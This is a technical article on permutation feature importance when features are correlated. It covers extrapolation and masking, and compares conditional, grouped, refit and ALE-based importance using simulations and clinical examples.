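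Altmann found a similar result in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, a chapter of an online textbook, using four equally influential features and 1,000 observations. In random forests, once the correlation between two of the features exceeded 0.5, those two had an average rank of about 1.5 and the two independent features about 3.5, where 1 is the most important. Support vector machines, another flexible type of model, showed a weaker form of the same effect. In linear models, the ranks varied without a clear pattern, as expected when all four features matter equally.

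Such errors can do practical harm when researchers use importance to choose features. A common procedure is to train a forest, discard the least important feature and repeat. Hooker and colleagues point out that this procedure could keep two strongly correlated features, each of which adds little once the other is present, and discard a more predictive one.

### Predictions where there is no data

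If $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9, a plot of one against the other shows a narrow diagonal band of points. Shuffling one feature scatters the points over the whole plot, including the two corners where one feature is high and the other low. Linear models, forests and neural networks behave differently in those corners.

In a linear model, changing $x_1$ by 0.5 changes the prediction by 0.5 times its coefficient, whatever the value of $x_2$, so the importance of $x_1$ does not depend on how the two features are related. This is correct in the simulation because the true relationship is linear. With real patients, a linear model's predictions in an empty corner rest on the assumption of linearity, and a stable importance score does not show that the assumption holds there. Correlation also makes the coefficients less precise. At a correlation of 0.9, their standard errors are about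 2.3 times as large as for independent features, which matters little with 2,000 observations and hardly any noise but could matter in a small clinical study.

A tree divides the range of feature values into boxes, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training patients in each. It has no formula to extend to feature combinations absent from the training data. A leaf that covers such combinations also includes some training patients, and the order of the splits determines which ones.

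Suppose the risk of death is 0.1 with normal creatinine and 0.5 with high creatinine, and urea has no effect of its own. In the training data, half of the patients have high levels of both and half have normal levels of both. Splits on urea and creatinine then separate the patients equally well, so half of the trees in a forest use one and half use the other.

| Creatinine | Urea | Trees using creatinine | Trees using urea | Forest | True risk |
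|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| High | High | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| High | Normal | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Normal | High | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The forest is perfectly calibrated for every patient in the data. Shuffling urea moves half of the patients into the last two rows, where the forest is wrong by 0.2. Their expected Brier score rises by 0.2² = 0.04, so the importance of urea, averaged over all patients, is 0.02. If the forest predicted the true risks in those rows too, the importance would be 0.

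Hooker and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained forests on 200 observations of an outcome that depended only on $x_1$, although a second feature, $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The predictions correctly followed $x_1$ alone where there was data but depended on both features in the corners without data, which inflated the importance of $x_2$.

This explains how an irrelevant feature gains importance, but not why $x_1$ and $x_2$ both gain it in the ten-feature simulation, where they matter equally. Hooker and colleagues add that the correlation strengthens the pair's joint signal. High values of $x_1$ usually come with high values of $x_2$, so the variance of their sum is almost twice what it would be if they were independent. Splitting on either feature therefore separates high outcomes from low especially well, so the forest splits on them more often.

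Neural networks fail in a different way. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same kind of data, with an outcome that depended only on $x_1$. The networks' predictions were similar near the training data but diverged widely in the empty corners of the feature space. They suspect this is related to the large swings that high-degree polynomials make beyond the range of their data.

Variation in predictions between networks raises importance even if the networks are right on average, because errors in either direction increase squared error. If the predictions in a corner of the feature space are correct on average but have a standard deviation of 0.3 between networks, the expected squared error there rises by 0.09. Repeating the shuffle many times doesn't remove this effect, because every repeat uses the same network with the same mistakes.

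### The effect of sample size and correlation

A correlation of 0.9 is high, so Hooker and colleagues also varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000. They lowered the coefficients of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to 0.8, which made both less important than $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. With small samples, even modest correlations made $x_1$ and $x_2$ appear more important than those three, particularly in the forests' out-of-bag scores. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. Under strong correlation, the pair's average rank, where higher means more important, never fell below 5. The correct value is 4, because $x_1$, $x_2$ and one other feature have a coefficient of 0.8 and share ranks 3 to 5.

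This difference is what we would expect if the model is extrapolating. When the correlation is weak, a larger sample eventually includes some patients with each unusual combination of feature values, and the model can learn from them, but when it is strong, even a large sample contains very few such patients. A hospital therefore can't rely on a large database to correct the scores of features that almost always rise and fall together.

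### Earlier findings in random forests

Researchers had noticed the inflation in random forests more than a decade before Hooker and Mentch attributed it to extrapolation. In 2008, Strobl and colleagues simulated an outcome from twelve features. The first four had pairwise correlations of 0.9 and coefficients of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were independent, and the first four of these had coefficients of −5, −5, −2 and 0, so each correlated feature could be compared with an independent one whose effect was the same size. Permutation importance greatly overstated the influence of the correlated features.

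They attributed part of the overstatement to shuffling and part to how trees grow. A tree's first split is chosen by evaluating each feature alone, so a feature with no effect of its own can look useful if it is correlated with one that has an effect. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) calculated the size of this bias in the same design. The fourth feature has a coefficient of 0 but a correlation of 0.78 with the outcome, entirely because of the first three features. The fifth has a coefficient of −5 but a correlation of only −0.36. A tree will therefore favor the fourth feature over the fifth for its first split.

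Later splits correct some of this, because they apply to patients whom the tree has already separated by other features. The scores also depend on how many features the algorithm considers at each split. If it considers only one, chosen at random, it often splits on an irrelevant stand-in because it has no other feature to compare. Nicodemus and colleagues found that raising this number from one to eight brought the scores closer to the pattern of the true coefficients, although the correlated features often still scored higher than their independent counterparts.

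Correlation alone barely raised unscaled importance. When Nicodemus and colleagues set all twelve coefficients to zero and kept the correlations, the correlated features scored only about 0.014 higher than the others, a difference they call negligible. Scaled importance, which the randomForest package computes by dividing the score by its standard error, was clearly higher for the correlated features even though no feature was related to the outcome. Correlated features thus gain unscaled importance mainly when at least one of them truly predicts the outcome.

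Nicodemus and colleagues also question whether the inflation is always a fault. Genetic markers that lie close together on a chromosome are correlated, so in a search for disease genes, high scores for a whole cluster of markers can help to locate the one that matters. Similarly inflated scores would mislead a researcher choosing which of several correlated blood tests to keep.

Hooker and Mentch also cite an earlier study, *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007), as evidence about correlation, but the features in its simulations were independent and its findings concern the number of categories. The simulated datasets had 120 observations and five features, one continuous and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When no feature was related to the outcome, the average permutation importance was close to zero for all five, but the scores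 varied most for the feature with 20 categories. A tree has more ways to split such a feature, so it uses the feature more often by chance.

In a single study, this variation can put an irrelevant feature at the top of the ranking. In simulations, a two-category feature defined two groups, and the outcome occurred in 40% of one group and 60% of the other. Standard random forests ranked that feature first in only 41% of simulations. Forests that used trees designed to avoid this preference, and samples drawn without replacement, ranked it first in 73%. A clinical dataset that combines yes-or-no symptoms with a code for one of 20 wards could have this problem even if no features are correlated.

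### Masking by near-copies

The invented forest for creatinine and urea also shows the opposite distortion. If a model used only creatinine, shuffling creatinine would change half of the predictions by 0.4, and its importance would be 0.08. In the forest, which relies equally on creatinine and urea, the change is 0.2 and the importance is 0.02, a quarter as much, even though both models depend equally on kidney function.

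The loss grows quickly with the number of copies. If a model averages over $m$ near-identical features, shuffling one of them changes the prediction by only $1/m$ of the full effect. Because squared error squares that change, each feature receives

$$PI_{\text{each}} \approx \frac{PI_{\text{single}}}{m^2}$$

where $PI_{\text{single}}$ is the importance that one feature would have if the model used it alone. With ten near-copies, each has 1% of that importance, and all ten scores together add up to only a tenth of it. Altmann describes a model of heart attack risk that includes a person's weight yesterday. Adding today's weight gives the model almost no new information, but the importance of weight is then divided between the two features.

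The scikit-learn example *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* demonstrates the problem on the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, a real dataset in which 30 measurements of cell nuclei help distinguish malignant from benign tumours. Many of the measurements are nearly redundant. For example, the radius, perimeter and area of a round nucleus all carry the same information.

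A random forest of 100 trees classified 97% of the test patients correctly. Shuffling any one feature in the training data lowered accuracy by at most 0.012, or about five of the 426 training patients. On the test data, the changes in accuracy appeared to be due to chance. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that no feature matters, even though the model is accurate. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, which probably hides the features' importance further.

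To test the explanation, the developers grouped the features by their correlations, kept one from each group and trained a new forest. Its test accuracy was again 97%, so the discarded features had added almost nothing. However, the program keeps whichever feature comes first in each group, so a different column order could change which features remain and appear important. Permutation importance for the reduced model shows which groups matter, but not whether radius is a better marker than perimeter.

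Masking depends on how the model was fitted. Some algorithms rely mostly on one of two nearly identical features, which then gets a high score while the other scores near zero. A reader who sees a low score for urea therefore can't tell whether the model doesn't use kidney function or gets the same information from creatinine.

Inflation and masking can affect the same pair of features. In the ten-feature simulation, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a correct importance of 0.167. Shuffling both together, so that each patient receives another patient's pair of values, would give about 0.63 under the true formula, almost twice the sum of the separate scores. A forest could therefore overstate $x_1$ relative to its coefficient and still understate how much the prediction depends on the pair. Remedies include shuffling related features as a group, drawing new values that fit the patient's other features,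 and retraining the model.

### Detecting the problem

The usual first check, a table of Pearson correlations, can miss non-linear dependence. Spearman correlation, which the scikit-learn demonstration uses, replaces values with their ranks, so it captures curves that always rise or always fall, but not U-shaped ones. Many clinical features are categorical, and neither coefficient suits them well. For these, Strobl and colleagues (2008) suggest using the p-values of independence tests, which are comparable across features of different types.

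Checking features two at a time can also miss dependence among three or more. The anion gap, a marker of acid build-up, is the sodium level minus the chloride and bicarbonate levels, so the three together determine it exactly even though none does alone. A more general check is to train a flexible model to predict each feature from all the others. If it predicts a feature well, shuffling that feature will create many implausible records.

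Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, measure the extrapolation directly. Their test, whose name stands for Test for Reliable Interpretation via Permutation, applies to random forests and other models made of trees. When a record reaches a leaf, the prediction comes from the training patients in that leaf. If those patients are very different from the record, the tree is extrapolating. For a record $x$ in a forest of $T$ trees, the test computes the average distance

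$$D(x) = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{z \in L_t(x)} d(x, z)}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}|L_t(x)|}$$

where $L_t(x)$ is the set of training patients who share a leaf with $x$ in tree $t$, $|L_t(x)|$ is their number, and $d$ is the distance between two records.

Even real records lie some distance from their neighbours, so the test needs a baseline. Before training, the analyst adds a column of random numbers independent of everything else. The analyst then shuffles the feature of interest and computes $D$ for every patient, and repeats this with the random column shuffled instead. The test statistic is the average difference between each patient's two distances.

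To find out how large a difference could arise by chance, the analyst repeatedly swaps the two labels at random within each patient and recalculates the average. The p-value is the share of these averages more extreme than the original. A low p-value indicates that shuffling the feature moves records further from the training data than shuffling pure noise does.

The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that if the feature causes no extrapolation, swapping the labels does not change the distribution of the data. Foote and Krizanc consider this assumption clearly satisfied when the average difference is zero, but strictly, the differences must also be symmetric around zero.

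In Foote and Krizanc's first simulation, eight features contributed equally to the outcome, and two of them had a correlation of 0.75. Across ten datasets of 500 observations, the p-values for the correlated pair were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-value for each independent feature was well above 0.5. The test also detected dependence between two uncorrelated features, the sine and cosine of the same random angle.

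In a third simulation, six of the eight features formed two groups of three, with correlations of 0.75 within each group. Permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, while conditional importance, in which the new values fit the patient's other features, ranked them first. The test gave low p-values for the six correlated features. When the correlation within one group was only 0.25, that group's scores were barely inflated, and the middle half of its p-values ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7.

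Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the truth, although it measures something different from ordinary permutation importance. Without extrapolation, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a median of 0.5, but the medians for the independent features in the third simulation were above 0.75. The random column may therefore not be a perfectly neutral baseline. The distances also depend on units, so a platelet count in the hundreds would outweigh a creatinine of 1 mg/dL unless the analyst rescaled the features.

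The test also loses power as the number of features grows, because in many dimensions all records are far apart. In simulations with 50 to 150 observations, it increasingly failed to distinguish correlated from independent features as the number of features rose from 10 to 250. Foote and Krizanc first condensed 630 genes in a prostate cancer dataset into seven combined features. The three with the largest gaps between ordinary and conditional importance also had the lowest p-values, but the evidence was weak because there were only 34 test patients.

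A low p-value suggests that shuffling produced implausible records, but it does not show whether the importance score is too high or too low. Near-copies that mask each other have scores that are too low, and shuffling them also produces implausible records. The p-value does not measure the size of the error either, because even slight extrapolation can be statistically significant in a large test set.

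### Questions for which extrapolation is legitimate

Whether extrapolation is a fault depends on what the score is meant to describe. Hooker and colleagues treat the importance computed from a forest as an estimate of the importance the same calculation would give for the true relationship between features and outcome. By that standard, a score of 0.02 for urea is an error, because urea has no effect of its own on the risk. They distinguish this aim from auditing the model. For an audit, the score is correct, because the forest's predictions do change when urea changes.

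A hospital can have good reason to want the audit, because a deployed model will receive records that no real patient could have produced. Staff mistype values, laboratories change units, and software fills in missing results with averages. If the software fills in a normal urea value for a patient with failing kidneys, the hypothetical forest predicts a risk of 0.3 instead of 0.5. An analysis limited to plausible combinations of urea and creatinine would not reveal this weakness.

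Shuffling resembles recording errors in that the patient's condition and outcome stay the same while the recorded value becomes wrong, so the rise in prediction error measures real harm to the predictions. But shuffling corrupts the whole column, and the false values have the same distribution as the real ones. Actual errors are rarer and follow patterns, such as every creatinine value from one laboratory being 88 times too high after a change from mg/dL to µmol/L. Simulating the errors that a hospital expects would give a more relevant estimate of the harm.

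Shuffling urea values between patients can produce a record with high creatinine and normal urea. Unusual patients with this combination may exist, but shuffling does not reveal what would happen to them, because it pairs the record with the outcome of someone whose urea was actually high. The change in the prediction still describes how the model responds, but the change in the error does not show whether that response is right.

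## Conditional, grouped and refit importance

Analysts can use three methods to avoid or reduce the extrapolation that plain shuffling causes. For conditional importance, they replace a feature's values with ones that fit each patient's other features. For grouped importance, they shuffle several related features together. For refit importance, they remove or scramble a feature, retrain the model and measure the loss of accuracy. These methods can rank the same features differently.

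A small example shows how large the differences can be. Suppose a model predicts the severity of an illness as

$$\text{severity} = U + C + 0.5A$$

where $U$ is urea, $C$ is creatinine and $A$ is age, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Urea and creatinine are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, and age is independent of both. The formula is the true one, so the only errors are random noise, and the measure of accuracy is squared error. Permutation importance is twice the squared coefficient times the variance, which gives 2 for urea, 2 for creatinine and 0.5 for age.

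### Conditional importance

For conditional importance, the analyst draws each patient's new value from the feature's conditional distribution, ignoring the outcome:

$$CI_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y,\ f(\tilde{X}_j,\ X_{\setminus j})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y,\ f(X)\right)\right]$$

Here $X_{\setminus j}$ stands for the patient's other features, and $\tilde{X}_j$ is the new value of feature $j$, drawn from patients with the same values for those other features. The model stays the same.

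For a patient whose creatinine is two standard deviations above average, plain shuffling draws a urea value from the whole population, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Conditional sampling draws from a distribution with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so the new value is nearly always plausible. The variance of urea among patients with the same creatinine is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the conditional importance of urea is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38, and creatinine has the same score. Age stays at 0.5 because it is independent of the other two, and it now ranks first although its coefficient is half theirs. With these coefficients, age ranks first whenever the correlation between creatinine and urea exceeds about 0.87.

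The score of 0.38 measures how much urea adds to this model's accuracy when creatinine and age are already known, not how much the model depends on kidney function.

Strobl and colleagues developed a version for random forests in 2008. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the features to hold roughly constant, such as all those with a correlation of at least 0.2 with the feature of interest.
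2. In each tree, find every value at which the tree splits one of those features, and use these cut-points to divide the patients into cells.
3. Shuffle the feature of interest only among out-of-bag patients in the same cell.
4. Compute the tree's loss of accuracy and average it over all trees.

For example, if a tree splits creatinine at 100 and 200 µmol/L, a patient with a creatinine of 250 can receive a urea value only from another patient whose creatinine is above 200. The splits in the fitted trees define the cells within which values are permuted, so the method needs no additional model and works for both numeric and categorical variables.

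Strobl and colleagues tested the method on their simulation with twelve features, four of them strongly correlated. The two correlated features with large coefficients scored about as high as the two independent features with equally large coefficients. The correlated features with small or zero coefficients scored lower than under plain shuffling, but still too high.

Strobl and colleagues regard the equal scores as correct, but full conditioning would not have produced them. Each correlated feature keeps only about 13% of its variance once the other three are known, so under the true formula its conditional importance would be about 13% of that of an equally influential independent feature. The cells were probably too coarse to hold the other features fixed, which put the scores somewhere between plain and conditional importance. In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer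 and Strobl (2020) treat the threshold for choosing the conditioning features as a setting that moves the score towards one or the other.

Finer cells hold the other features more nearly constant but contain fewer patients, and a patient alone in a cell keeps the original value. Zhu and Apley (2025) point out in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* that with many features to condition on, the cells must be large to contain enough patients. Some extrapolation then remains.

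### Drawing plausible values

For models without trees, the analyst usually needs a second model that generates plausible values of one feature from the others. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package, compares two such samplers. One assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which makes it fast but limits it to numeric features. The other uses adversarial random forests, which handle both numeric and categorical features but take more computing time. In the package's example, two features have a correlation of 0.8, but only one affects the outcome. Conditional importance with the normal sampler correctly showed that the other feature adds nothing.

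A simpler method predicts the feature from the others by regression and shuffles the residuals (actual minus predicted values) among patients. Each patient's new value is their own prediction plus another patient's residual. According to *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), this requires an independence assumption that holds for independent or multivariate normal features but is restrictive in general. Clinical data often violate it. For example, creatinine varies much more among patients with kidney failure than among healthy people, so a large negative residual from a patient with kidney failure could give a healthy person a creatinine below zero.

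When the aim is only to detect irrelevant features, conditional importance works if either the prediction model or the sampler that generates replacement values is accurate. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) proves this property, called double robustness. An accurate model does not use an irrelevant feature, so replacing the feature's values changes nothing. If the model wrongly uses the feature but the sampler is accurate, the model predicts equally well on average with the new values.

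Conditional importance fails when other features determine a feature exactly. If urea and creatinine were always both high or both normal, the only plausible new value for either would be its original one, so each would have a conditional importance of 0 even in a model that depended entirely on them.

### Refit importance

Refit importance allows the model to adapt to the loss of a feature. In the most common version, often called leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the analyst trains a second model without the feature and subtracts the original model's error:

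$$RI_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y,\ f_{\setminus j}(X_{\setminus j})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y,\ f(X)\right)\right]$$

where $f_{\setminus j}$ is the model trained without feature $j$. If the severity model loses urea, retraining raises the coefficient of creatinine from 1 to 1.9, and the squared error increases by only 0.19. Removing creatinine instead also costs 0.19, and removing age costs 0.25.

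Refit importance is the relevant measure for a hospital that wants to stop ordering a blood test, but only if it also replaces the model. If the hospital kept the old model and filled in the average urea for everyone, the error would rise by 1, more than five times as much as with a refitted model.

Instead of deleting the feature, the analyst can also shuffle its column and retrain the model. Hooker and Mentch did this in earlier work to keep the number of features the same, which makes the two models easier to compare statistically. They also applied the method to a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature appeared important under the standard out-of-bag score but quite unimportant after retraining, probably because the dataset also records how warm it felt. They note that a researcher selecting features by the out-of-bag score might have kept temperature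 instead of the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

Refit importance requires training a new model for every feature, which may take too much computation when the model is large. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) calls the approach intractable for this reason and proposes conditional permutation, which takes less computation. Retraining also adds random variation. Two forests trained on the same features can differ slightly in accuracy, and this difference may exceed a weak feature's contribution.

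The scores compare the original model with a different one, so they do not describe how the original works. They also cannot be added up. In the example, removing either kidney test alone reduces the explained variance by 0.19, but removing both reduces it by 3.8, or 94%. A team that removed every low-scoring feature at once could therefore ruin the model. It should remove one feature at a time, retraining the model and recomputing the scores after each removal.

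Analysts can also change how the first model is trained. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome that depended equally on two features with a correlation of 0.5. Three irrelevant features each had a correlation of 0.8 with both, and a random forest's impurity importance ranked all three above the two relevant ones. Their method weights patients differently at each split so that the feature under consideration is no longer correlated with the others. In simulations this improved the importance scores, but stronger weighting lowered predictive accuracy. The method produces a new model, so it can't explain one that a hospital already uses.

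### The link between conditional and refit importance

Conditional importance keeps the model and changes the data, while refit importance does the reverse. Hooker and Mentch proved that the two nevertheless agree for linear models, apart from a factor of two. The theorem applies to a linear regression fitted by least squares when each feature depends linearly on the others. Per patient, and ignoring terms that vanish in large samples,

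$$CI_j = 2\hat{\beta}_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j \mid x_{\setminus j}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad RI_j = \hat{\beta}_j^2\,\text{Var}(x_j \mid x_{\setminus j})$$

where $\text{Var}(x_j \mid x_{\setminus j})$ is the variance of the feature that the other features leave unexplained. Both scores for urea follow from its value of 0.19. The factor of two arises for the same reason as in plain shuffling.

In the theorem as printed, permute-and-retrain importance is also twice the value for deletion, but the proof implies that the two are about equal. A model trained on a permuted column gives that column a coefficient close to zero, so it makes nearly the same predictions as a model without the feature. Definitions of conditional importance also differ by a factor of two. *Disentangled Feature Importance* halves the value, which would give urea 0.19 instead of 0.38.

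Random forests and neural networks have no such exact result, but Hooker and Mentch found the same pattern in their ten-feature simulation. With 200 observations, conditional and refit measures ranked the features in about the same order for forests, networks and linear models. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, all of these measures ranked those two lower.

Hooker and Mentch call this reduction the compensation effect, because the remaining features make up for the missing one. For a linear model, dividing the reduced importance by the share of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain recovers the permutation importance. For urea, this is 0.38 / 0.19 = 2. For other models the correction is only approximate, and they consider it more reliable to remove pairs of features together and retrain.

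### Grouped importance

The definition of grouped importance in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) is the same as for permutation importance, except that a whole set of features comes from another patient:

$$GI_G = \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y,\ f(\tilde{X}_G,\ X_{\setminus G})\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L\left(Y,\ f(X)\right)\right]$$

where $G$ is the group and $\tilde{X}_G$ contains all of its values from one randomly chosen patient. The links within the group survive, so a patient never receives high urea with normal creatinine unless someone in the data had both.

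The severity model adds urea and creatinine, and their sum has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. Shuffling them as a pair therefore gives an importance of 2 × 3.8 = 7.6, about 15 times that of age. The separate permutation scores add up to only 4, because they leave out the variance added by the correlation between the two features. The conditional scores add up to 0.76.

Grouping also solves the problem of nearly identical features masking each other's importance. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) simulated an outcome that depended on one feature and varied that feature's correlation with a second. At a correlation of 1, the fitted model gave each feature half of the importance. With no correlation, the second feature had almost none. The importance of the pair did not change with the correlation.

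A grouped score takes no more computation than an ordinary one, but it does not show which member of the group matters. It also depends on the signs of the coefficients. If creatinine had a coefficient of −1, the two terms would nearly cancel out in most patients, and the grouped importance would be 0.4, although each separate permutation importance would still be 2.

The analyst must also decide which features belong together. Medical knowledge may suggest grouping them into kidney tests, liver tests and vital signs, while their correlations may suggest other groups. Large groups tend to score higher than small ones because they contain more information. Shuffling a group can still make the model extrapolate if the group is strongly related to features outside it, for example if kidney tests are strongly related to age.

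### Whether correlated features should score low

Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional sampling or retraining because both keep the model's predictions within the range of the data. Zhu and Apley agree that extrapolation makes permutation importance unreliable, but they consider it just as serious to understate the importance of correlated features. They analyse a linear model like the one above, in which the correlated features have larger coefficients than the independent one. As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional importance of both correlated features falls to zero, so the weak independent feature appears to matter most.

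In their view, a feature's importance in an additive model should depend only on that feature's own term. One reason is that a correlation between features may not hold. For example, at a hospital that treats many patients with bleeding in the gut, urea would vary more independently of creatinine, so its full coefficient would affect the predictions.

This argument is strongest for describing a fixed model. It is weaker as a claim about patients, because the separate coefficients of strongly correlated features are imprecise and depend on the assumption of linearity.

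Much of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "importance". The letter *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* concludes that giving a feature a high score only because it is correlated with an influential one is not outright wrong, but may surprise users of regression, whose coefficients describe each feature with the others held constant. For the severity model, 2 and 0.38 are both correct scores for urea. A hospital worried about recording errors needs the larger score, while a doctor who knows the patient's creatinine and wants to know what urea adds needs the smaller one.

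### Importance from accumulated local effects

Zhu and Apley propose a measure that neither extrapolates far nor penalizes correlated features. It builds on the ALE plot, which averages small changes in prediction within narrow intervals of a feature and adds up the averages. The variance of an ALE curve across patients is a simple measure of importance. However, the curve is an average, so it can hide interactions, as a partial dependence plot can.

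Their path-based version keeps the individual changes:

1. Divide the feature's range into $K$ intervals with equal numbers of patients.
2. For each patient, compute the change in prediction as the feature moves from the lower to the upper end of the patient's interval, leaving all other features unchanged.
3. Link these changes into paths, each of which contains one patient's change from every interval.
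4. Add up the changes along each path to obtain a curve, and shift the curves so that they all equal zero at a common point near the middle.
5. Calculate the variance of the curves over all paths and all patients' values of the feature.

If the feature has no interactions, all the curves are identical and the path-based variance equals the variance of the ordinary ALE curve. Zhu and Apley prove that an interaction always makes it larger. In one of their examples, two independent features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the prediction is $0.5 + 2x_1x_2$. The slope for $x_1$ is $2x_2$, which ranges from 0 to 2 with an average of 1. The variance is 0.083 for the average curve and 0.111 for the separate curves, and the difference is due to the interaction.

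The score depends on how the analyst links the changes. The analyst can link the smallest changes from every interval, then the second smallest, and so on. For a jagged model such as a random forest, this puts random errors of the same sign in the same path and inflates the score. Zhu and Apley therefore prefer connected paths, which link patients whose other features are similar. To group these patients, a tree repeatedly splits them at the median of another feature, choosing the feature that best separates large changes from small ones.

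For the severity model, the method gives 1 for urea, 1 for creatinine and 0.25 for age, whatever the correlation. Each value is half the feature's permutation importance. But like SHAP, the method does not use patients' outcomes, so a feature that the model uses can still score highly even if using it does not improve the predictions.

In one test of the measure on simulated data, Zhu and Apley trained 100 neural networks, each on 200 observations of two features that were almost identical and about equally important. The scores below are square roots, with the standard deviation across networks in parentheses.

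| | First feature | Second feature | Average difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-based ALE importance (connected) | 0.289 (0.034) | 0.308 (0.031) | 0.050 |
| Permutation importance | 0.474 (0.130) | 0.513 (0.187) | 0.139 |

Both methods were about right on average, but permutation importance varied much more between networks. In the worst case it gave the two features 0.20 and 0.93, compared with 0.20 and 0.38 for the ALE measure.

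Another test used 10,000 observations and four features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Because the first and second features interacted, they should have tied for the highest total importance, with the third below them. Permutation importance and the connected ALE measure both found this order for a neural network. For a random forest, permutation importance gave 2.29, 1.87 and 2.01, wrongly placing the third feature above the second. The connected ALE measure gave 1.69, 1.65 and 1.24, correctly ranking the third feature last. Boosted trees, the forest and the network were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, so comparing their accuracy would not have shown which permutation scores were unreliable.

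The choice of method mattered less on real data. For a neural network predicting bicycle rentals from ten features, the two methods produced similar rankings, with the hour first and whether it was a working day second. The ALE measure also showed an interaction between these two features. The working-day feature scored only 0.09 from the average curve but 0.56 from the paths, because rush-hour peaks occur only on working days. The ALE measure took about three seconds per feature on a laptop, compared with 10 to 60 seconds for 50 shuffles.

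These results support the measure as a description of the fitted function, but they do not show that it is better than conditional importance. This is because Zhu and Apley considered conditional measures inappropriate and excluded them from the simulations, and they defined the correct answers by the variance of each feature's own terms.

### Three proposals by Borgonovo and colleagues

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues take the opposite standard in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. They treat conditional importance as the correct answer and propose three ways to compute importance without unrestricted shuffling:

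- **Gaussian conditional model reliance.** The analyst converts each feature to a normal distribution by its ranks, predicts it from the others, shuffles the residuals, adds them back and converts the result to the original scale. Without the conversion, shuffled residuals can produce values outside the feature's range.
- **Gaussian knockoffs.** After the same conversion, the analyst replaces the feature with a knockoff, which is an artificial copy that preserves the relationships among the features but contains no further information about the outcome.
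- **ALE-based indices.** One index averages the squared changes in prediction across the intervals of an ALE plot. The other averages the squared slopes.

Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the Gaussian methods generate data with the right distribution if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between features, that is, if the features are jointly normal after the conversion by ranks. Clinical data may not satisfy this condition, especially if they include yes-or-no features.

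They tested all three on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation. The correct conditional importance of each of the first two features falls from 0.167 with no correlation between them to 0.033 with a correlation of 0.9, below the 0.044 for a feature with half their coefficient. Both Gaussian methods came close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks but varied more for random forests.

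The index of squared changes was far from the correct values and ranks. It also depends on the number of intervals, and for a linear model, halving the interval width cuts the index to a quarter. The index of squared slopes gave the first two features the same importance as the independent features with the same coefficient, which is correct by Zhu and Apley's standard but not by that of conditional importance.

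The second test used house values in 506 areas around Boston. For a linear regression with interactions, plain shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220. Predicting the average value for every area would have a squared error of 84, so most of this score must come from absurd predictions. The Gaussian residual method reduced the importance to 0.72, while the knockoff method reduced it only to 54. Both methods are meant to estimate the same quantity, so a conditional score can depend heavily on the sampler. For a random forest on the same data, restricting the shuffles made much less difference.

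### Groups and retraining in an Alzheimer's study

Clinical researchers have combined grouping with retraining. In *Functional activity level reported by an informant is an early predictor*, Vik, Kociński and colleagues (2023) studied 680 patients with mild cognitive impairment, 320 of whom later developed Alzheimer's disease. They trained a random forest on data from 540 of the patients, using 11 features that included memory tests, brain volumes from scans and a questionnaire that relatives completed about everyday tasks. The forest correctly classified 73% of the 140 holdout patients.

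Three of the features were scores from the same word-learning test, and two were parts of a trail-making test, in which patients connect numbers and letters in order. Vik and colleagues treated each set as a group and computed grouped permutation importance with 2,000 shuffles. Separately, they retrained the forest without each group or single feature in turn.

The word-learning test, the questionnaire and the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, had the highest permutation scores. After retraining, the word-learning test and the questionnaire remained important, but the trail-making test rose to the same level as hippocampus volume. The volume of the brain's lateral ventricles had a negative score with both methods.

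The change may have occurred because memory tests contain some of the same information as hippocampus volume, so a retrained forest can partly use them in its place. It could also be due to chance, since one patient is 0.7% of the holdout set and 2,000 shuffles can't reduce the uncertainty from having so few patients. The agreement on the word-learning test and the questionnaire is therefore more convincing than the changed position of the trail-making test. The word-learning test also had the advantage of being a group of three features.

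### Choosing a measure

The table gives the measure for several clinical questions, with scores from the severity model.

| Clinical question | Measure | Kidney tests | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much accuracy would the current model lose if one test's results were assigned to the wrong patients? | Permutation importance | 2 each | 0.5 |
| How much does one test add to the current model when the other features are known? | Conditional importance | 0.38 each | 0.5 |
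| Could the hospital drop one blood test and retrain the model? | Refit importance | 0.19 each | 0.25 |
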